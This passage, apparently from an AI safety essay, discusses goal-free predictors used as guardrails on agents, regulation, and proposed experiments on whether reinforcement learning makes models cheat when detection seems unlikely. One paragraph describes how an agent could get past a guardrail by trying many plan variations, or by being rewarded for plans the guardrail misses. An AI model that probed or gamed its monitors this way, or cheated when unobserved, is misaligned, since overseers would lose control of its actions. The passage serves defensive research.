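It is less clear how much ability a predictor would lose by having no goals. Bengio and colleagues argue that it could still do a great deal of science by considering several theories at once and suggesting the experiments most likely to distinguish them, which people would then carry out. Training on proofs checked by Lean is a borderline case. Whether Lean accepts a proof doesn't depend on events in the world, but the model's own attempts would determine what it learned next, whereas the 2026 design calls for training that depends only on fixed data and prior assumptions.

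Someone would have to add goals from outside before a predictor could run a company or operate a computer. The 2026 design puts these goals in separate code that people can inspect, and the predictor checks each action. This design would probably be slower than an agent trained directly on results. Customers want such agents, and a company that refused to build them would leave the market to others. A regulator could change that by restricting every company at once. Cohen and Hutter had this in mind when they asked for different rules for imitators and long-term planners.

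A company that used the predictor only as a guardrail would give up much less, since it could keep its agents and would only have to accept extra computation and some wrongly blocked actions. Bengio and colleagues propose this use partly for that reason, in case society builds powerful agents anyway. For the short term, they suggest adapting existing language models for this role, though they admit these are not fully reliable.

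A guardrail also has to withstand the agent it supervises. If it wrongly passes one harmful plan in 10,000, an agent that can try 100,000 variations will find about ten that pass. Rewarding the agent for plans that pass would train it to find harmful plans that the guardrail misses, much as policies learn to exploit a learned reward model. Developers would need to limit the number of attempts and keep the guardrail's verdicts out of the agent's training.

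### Evidence that could separate these views

The most direct experiment would be to give copies of one base model different amounts of reinforcement learning, then give each copy the same training in good character. Testers would then put the copies in unfamiliar situations where cheating would help them and detection looks unlikely. If reinforcement learning weakens the human conduct learned in pretraining, copies that received more reinforcement learning should cheat more, and the character training should correct less of their cheating. If training selects a character, the amount of reinforcement learning should matter less than what the rewarded behaviour implied about the Assistant, and inoculation prompting should keep working.

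In a second test, researchers could prompt the base model to continue a story about a dishonest contractor and calculate the probability it assigns to the trained model's misconduct. A reasonable probability would suggest that training had selected an existing character. If the misconduct remained vastly improbable under every character researchers tried, rewards had probably produced something new. Researchers could also check whether suppressing the feature linked to disreputable characters still prevents misconduct after much more reinforcement learning.

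Researchers need to build a working goal-free predictor using the same training data and computing power as an ordinary model. Developers would give up little by using it if it nearly matched the ordinary model at forecasting and mathematics, but few companies would choose it without a legal requirement if it fell as far behind as AlphaStar's imitation policies did.
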